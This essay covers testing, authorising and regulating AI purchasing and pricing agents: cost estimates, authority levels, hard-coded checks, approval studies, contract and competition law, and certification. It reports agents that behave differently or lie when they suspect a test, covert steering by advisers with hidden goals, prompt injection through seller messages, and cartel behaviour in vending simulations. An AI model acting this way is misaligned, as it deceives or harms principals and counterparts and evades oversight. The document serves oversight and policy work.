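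A model that notices it is being tested may not behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues that found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But models sometimes recognize a test without saying so, and the research did not test whether they would lie to a supplier about a price.

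An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. An agent that can't work out expected sales won't become able to because it suspects a test, so measurements of losing deals and poor bargaining should mostly hold up. But an agent could easily tell the truth when it thinks someone is checking, so a clean record on lies is weaker evidence than a clean record on arithmetic. Suspicion can also make an agent look worse than it is, if it treats an honest supplier as a trap.

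Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognize by using old emails, real product names and the software the agent will use at work. They can also measure how often the agent mentions being tested. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) found that an AI character described as wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and suggests measuring the rate for each configuration. A prompt that tells a purchasing agent to beware of tricks might have the same effect. During the trial on real contracts, the firm can check the agent's statements to suppliers against company records. A marked rise in false statements compared with the earlier tests would suggest that those tests were too easy to recognize.

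### Is all this testing worth the money?

The cost of testing depends mostly on how many agents interact and for how long. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, to run 74 of their scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents. They say most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. Testing how two agents bargain is far cheaper. If a negotiation uses 20,000 tokens, all 1,800 would use 36 million. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $180, compared with $17,000 for the team scenarios.

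Staff time will probably cost more than tokens, because someone has to write the scenarios, check the counterparts and read the messages. Even a small test isn't worthwhile for a person selling one used keyboard, who can sensibly approve the sale personally instead. But a firm with 10,000 contracts would lose $23,900 if 1% of them each lost $239, as one of the bad contracts in Liang and Xu's study would have done. If each contract were worth $10,000, conceding an extra 2% on all of them would cost the firm $2 million.

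## How much authority should a tested agent get, and who can demand the tests?

Testing lets a firm estimate how often its agent makes a bad deal. To decide how much authority to give the agent, the firm also needs to know what a bad deal would cost and whether it could cancel one after noticing the mistake.

### Four levels of authority

| Level | What the agent does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
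| Advising | Searches, compares and drafts, while a person negotiates | Rare, large deals that nobody can undo, such as buying a building |
| Proposing | Negotiates, but a person approves each deal | Large or unusual contracts |
| Committing within limits | Closes any deal that meets fixed rules | Frequent purchases that are small or easy to cancel |
| Acting freely | Decides what to trade and on what terms | Cases where the principal can afford to lose everything the agent controls |

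Anthropic let the agents in Project Deal act freely, but each had only $100 and a few of its owner's belongings to trade.

For most firms, the practical question is whether a person should approve each deal. A rough answer comes from comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents:

saving per review = rate of losing deals × share that reviewers catch × loss per losing deal

Suppose an agent made no losing deals in 300 test negotiations. Its true rate of losing deals could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the bad deals they see, and each review costs $15 in staff time. For a purchase that could lose the company $200, a review saves at most 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60 on average, which is less than it costs. For a contract that could lose $50,000, a review saves up to $400 on average. At the 1% rate, reviews are worth their cost when the possible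 loss is above $1,875.

A firm shouldn't rely on this average if a single loss could bankrupt it. An agent that has earned the authority to buy office supplies should go back to proposing purchases when it moves on to machinery.

The loss in the formula is the amount the firm can't recover. A $3,000 order of standard laptops that the supplier will take back may need less scrutiny than a $2,000 order of custom parts. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can't reverse a deal with another organisation on its own. The supplier may already have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors, and settling a dispute takes far longer than it takes two agents to sign a deal.

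An agent that posts prices can also lose money on many orders before anyone notices. If it sets a price $20 below cost and 300 orders arrive overnight, the firm loses $6,000. The firm should therefore limit both how far the agent can move a price and how many orders it can accept at the new price.

An agent could earn more authority as its record grows. Reid and colleagues suggest assessing one somewhat like an apprentice, though they add that nobody can discipline an AI or hold it accountable. They also recommend keeping some decisions for people, who may otherwise lose the skills they need to supervise the agent.

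### Checks that don't rely on the model's judgment

Ordinary software can enforce a limit even after a counterpart has talked the agent out of it.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Profit check before signing | Losing deals | A poor price that still leaves a profit |
| Spending cap | Purchases that are too large | Goods sold too cheaply |
| Escalation rule | Deals that meet a set trigger | Bad deals just below the trigger |
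| Stop control | Further deals after someone notices a problem | Contracts that the agent has already signed |

A profit check has to take its costs from a database that the agent can't edit. If the agent supplies the figures, it can misread a price and then approve its own mistake. The check also requires a value for each purchase, which is easy to work out for goods that a shop resells but hard for a consultant's advice.

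A spending cap should cover the total as well as each purchase. With a $5,000 limit per order but no limit on the total, an agent could spend $49,000 through ten orders of $4,900. An agent that sells also needs a minimum price.

The timing of a check also matters. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it signs a contract above the new limit. Software that checked the limit again at signing would have blocked the deal.

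Escalation rules work best with triggers that software can measure, such as a high price, a new supplier or an unusually long contract. A rule that tells the agent to ask when it's unsure still depends on the model's judgment. The vending agents in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom accepted forged board minutes without asking anyone outside, so such a rule might not have helped.

A stop control should also shut down any helper agents the main agent has started, or they may go on buying. It can't cancel a signed contract, but the control can be more useful with a clearance period, a delay before the agents' agreement takes effect, during which either principal can withdraw.

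Other errors can pass all four checks. Reid and colleagues describe two agents that share an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent expects 18 bags on March 7, while the supplier's expects 18 crates on July 3. Defining the units and date format in advance would prevent this mistake.

Software can also protect private information. An agent could work with a placeholder for its owner's address. A separate program would insert the real address only after the owner approved a visit. Muse would then have had no address to give the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard. But none of these checks would catch an invented quote, a price agreement with a rival or a concession that still leaves some profit. A firm has to look for those in tests and message records.

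### Is human approval enough?

An approval step seems to leave the important decisions with a person. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar assumption about experts who hand work to an agent. It also describes a trial of that assumption that the company published in October.

In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice program. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to make four choices of method with no single right answer. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

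For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had an assigned preference. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Many of the analysts may not have had an opinion yet. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

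A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favored. Its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But the four earlier flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion through the choices that led up to it, without arguing for it.

The analysts' accounts mostly didn't show this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. So asking approvers whether they made up their own minds is a poor way to check whether an agent influenced them.

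Working without AI might have been worse. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. With AI, the median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The trial provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would approve a contract that loses money, because whether a contract loses money has a right answer that the reviewer can check. The trial also used a single task with made-up data, and the agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, while an experienced buyer usually knows the going price.

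But a purchasing agent also makes choices that have no single right answer, such as which suppliers to contact, whether faster delivery justifies a higher price, and when to stop haggling. Someone who sees only the winning offer approves all of those choices without having considered them. An agent can also have preferences without being instructed to. KIberblick reports that Claude Code chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side. A person approving deals is therefore probably better at catching losing deals than concessions, though nobody has run this trial with contracts.

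Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a similar result from a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a secret goal of promoting a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, and 79% to 87% of the people they advised still called them helpful. A shopping agent could acquire such a goal from the company that supplies it or from instructions hidden in a seller's message, and its owner might then approve a worse purchase and still consider the agent helpful.

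Expertise may help if people use it to check an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience did the same data science task with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the results, but finished less of it.

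If an agent proposes 1,000 deals a day and each review takes three minutes, the firm needs 50 hours of review a day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agent down when the queue exceeds it. If only 60 of the 1,000 deals could lose more than the break-even amount, reviewing those would take three hours.

A person can also approve the plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so Claude Code can show its whole plan before it starts. A buyer could approve a list of suppliers, a maximum price and the concessions the agent may offer. The buyer should write down an expected price before reading the plan, to avoid simply following the agent's preference. KIberblick gives similar advice and suggests asking the agent for the best argument against its own recommendation.

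### Whom does the agent's deal bind?

A contract made by an AI agent usually binds the principal, even if no person read the terms. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law adopted by every state except New York, lets two electronic agents form a contract that nobody has reviewed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

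English courts reach a similar result through general contract law. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the court found that a driver had made a contract with a car park through its automatic ticket machine. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law could handle contracts made by software.

EU countries apply their own contract laws. The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but it applies only in countries that have enacted it. By default, it attributes a system's actions to the person using the system. It offers an exception for actions that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that. The exception might help a shop whose agent gives a games console to a customer who has just tricked it, but it wouldn't help a buyer whose agent paid 85 when the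 seller would have taken 70.

A private limit on an agent's authority doesn't necessarily release the firm from a deal that exceeds it either. A firm can be liable for a deal that a human agent had no authority to make if the firm led the other side to believe the agent had that authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the comparison is loose, but a supplier who has dealt with a firm's AI agent for months could reasonably expect the firm to honor the agent's orders.

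A signed mandate, like the one Anthropic has explored, could make the limits of an agent's authority clearer. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) compares it to a power of attorney. A counterpart who could see the relevant limits would have a harder time claiming that the agent appeared to have more authority. But the mandate would have to keep the reservation price private, or the counterpart could demand exactly that amount.

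In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was also asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. According to 凤凰网, the company was working on norms for negotiations between models, including how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart. Such norms could discourage invented quotes, but a principal would need to know whether the agent was also instructed to leave some money for the other side.

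Consumers in the EU and UK have 14 days to cancel most online purchases from businesses, including those made by their agents, under EU rules from 2011 and UK regulations from 2013. The right doesn't cover purchases by companies, purchases from private sellers, or certain goods, such as custom-made ones. The US has no general federal equivalent for online shopping. A shopping agent with the same spending limit is therefore riskier for someone in Chicago than for someone in London.

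### Who could require tests?

A firm that buys through an agent loses its own money when the agent bargains badly, so it already has a reason to test. An individual shopper has the same reason but can't run 1,800 negotiations to test an agent. A seller may profit when its agent keeps prices high, while its customers pay more. The argument for an outside testing requirement is strongest for such sellers.

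Reid and colleagues wrote their framework, which the Australian government released on August 10, 2026, partly to sort out who can act. The framework isn't a regulation, and its publication doesn't commit the government to anything. It distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Who can require tests of the whole system |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a marketplace or agreement | The marketplace operator, or the members jointly |
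| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody, unless participants adopt common standards |

A firm can move between these situations without noticing. If it built a purchasing agent to deal with human suppliers and one supplier starts using an agent to reply, the firm's agent is now dealing with a counterpart that the firm never tested it against.

Marketplaces are in a good position to require tests because they can exclude sellers who refuse. They could provide a shared test environment where sellers' agents interact before trading for real. Reid and colleagues also suggest monitoring for synchronised price changes and suspending the agents involved. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not be eager to bring prices down.

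Competition law gives regulators only part of the power they would need. The US Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998 cover agreements and concerted practices. If two firms' agents emailed each other to agree on a minimum price for water, as agents did in the vending simulations, the messages could be strong evidence of price fixing. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat pricing software as under the firm's control, much like an employee, so a firm can't defend itself by blaming the algorithm. But these laws generally don't prohibit a seller from independently keeping its price high after watching its rivals.

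The harm can be large even when agents exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models and had no way to communicate.

California's AB 325, a newer law on shared pricing software, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans using or distributing a pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade if two or more firms use the algorithm and it draws on competitors' data. It also reduced what plaintiffs must allege to bring a case. Two shops wouldn't break this law just by buying the same AI model.

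Consumer law covers what an agent tells customers. A business whose agent promises refunds and then withholds them could face action under the US Federal Trade Commission Act or the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. In the UK, new rules banning unfair practices took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the competition authority fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court.

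These laws give firms a reason to test, but they don't set a test that a bargaining agent must pass. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does require testing for a list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. The list doesn't include ordinary purchasing, haggling or retail pricing.

Economists have proposed auditing pricing algorithms directly. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, would have a regulator examine the data that a seller's algorithm has collected. For each price the seller charged, the auditor looks at all the periods with that price and estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different one, given its rivals' actual prices. The average missed profit is called calibrated regret:

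calibrated regret = profit with the best replacement for each price − actual profit

In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 earn 33.8 each. Either could have earned 41.2 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of 7.4 per period and would fail the audit. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so both have zero regret and would pass.

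The audit doesn't require proof of an agreement or access to the model's reasoning. It would also catch agents that charge too much out of habit, whose prices hurt buyers just as much. But it needs enough variation in prices to estimate what other prices would have earned. A follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) relaxes that requirement but shows that a seller can pass by exaggerating its costs, so the regulator would have to check costs too. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for example, a seller whose real cost is 1 could make the monopoly price look competitive by claiming a cost of about 1.53.

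Certification would test an agent before it trades. Colliander reports that Anthropic's Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. Brokers and advisers must also pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they understand their clients. Project Swap included such a test, and agents agreed with their owners on 61% of pairs of books. A certifier would have to decide what score is high enough, and should probably require a higher one for agents that buy houses than for agents that trade books.

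### The case against mandatory tests

Testing two bargaining agents takes little computing, but an official certificate would also require paperwork, staff and waiting. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behavior they can't fully describe. A legal requirement could make that problem worse, and some of the blocked agents would have saved their principals money.

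A certificate could also become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 5 readily joined cartels in vending games, but its successor did not. If certification took six months, firms might be allowed to use only a model that its developer had already replaced. Developers could train their models on a published test, which would raise scores without necessarily improving behavior in real deals.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must look at how a firm deploys its pricing agent as well as at the agent's prompt and model. Certifying the model alone therefore wouldn't be enough. But if every change to the data feed required a new certificate, firms would have a reason to avoid improvements.

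The cost would fall most heavily on small firms. If a certificate costs $50,000 and a seller needs four a year, the $200,000 total is 2% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million, but only 0.02% for one with sales of $1 billion. Large firms could then afford better agents and use them against smaller suppliers, the inequality Vaccaro warned about.

These objections are strongest for agents that risk only their own principal's money. A rule could exempt those agents and cover pricing agents, whose mistakes other people pay for. Exempting small sellers too would reduce the cost of testing but leave a gap, because a thousand small shops might all use the same pricing product. It would make more sense to base the exemption on how many sellers use a product, and have its vendor pay for the tests. The vendor would need to test the range of settings it offers, and a shop that changed the agent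 beyond that range would have to test its own version.
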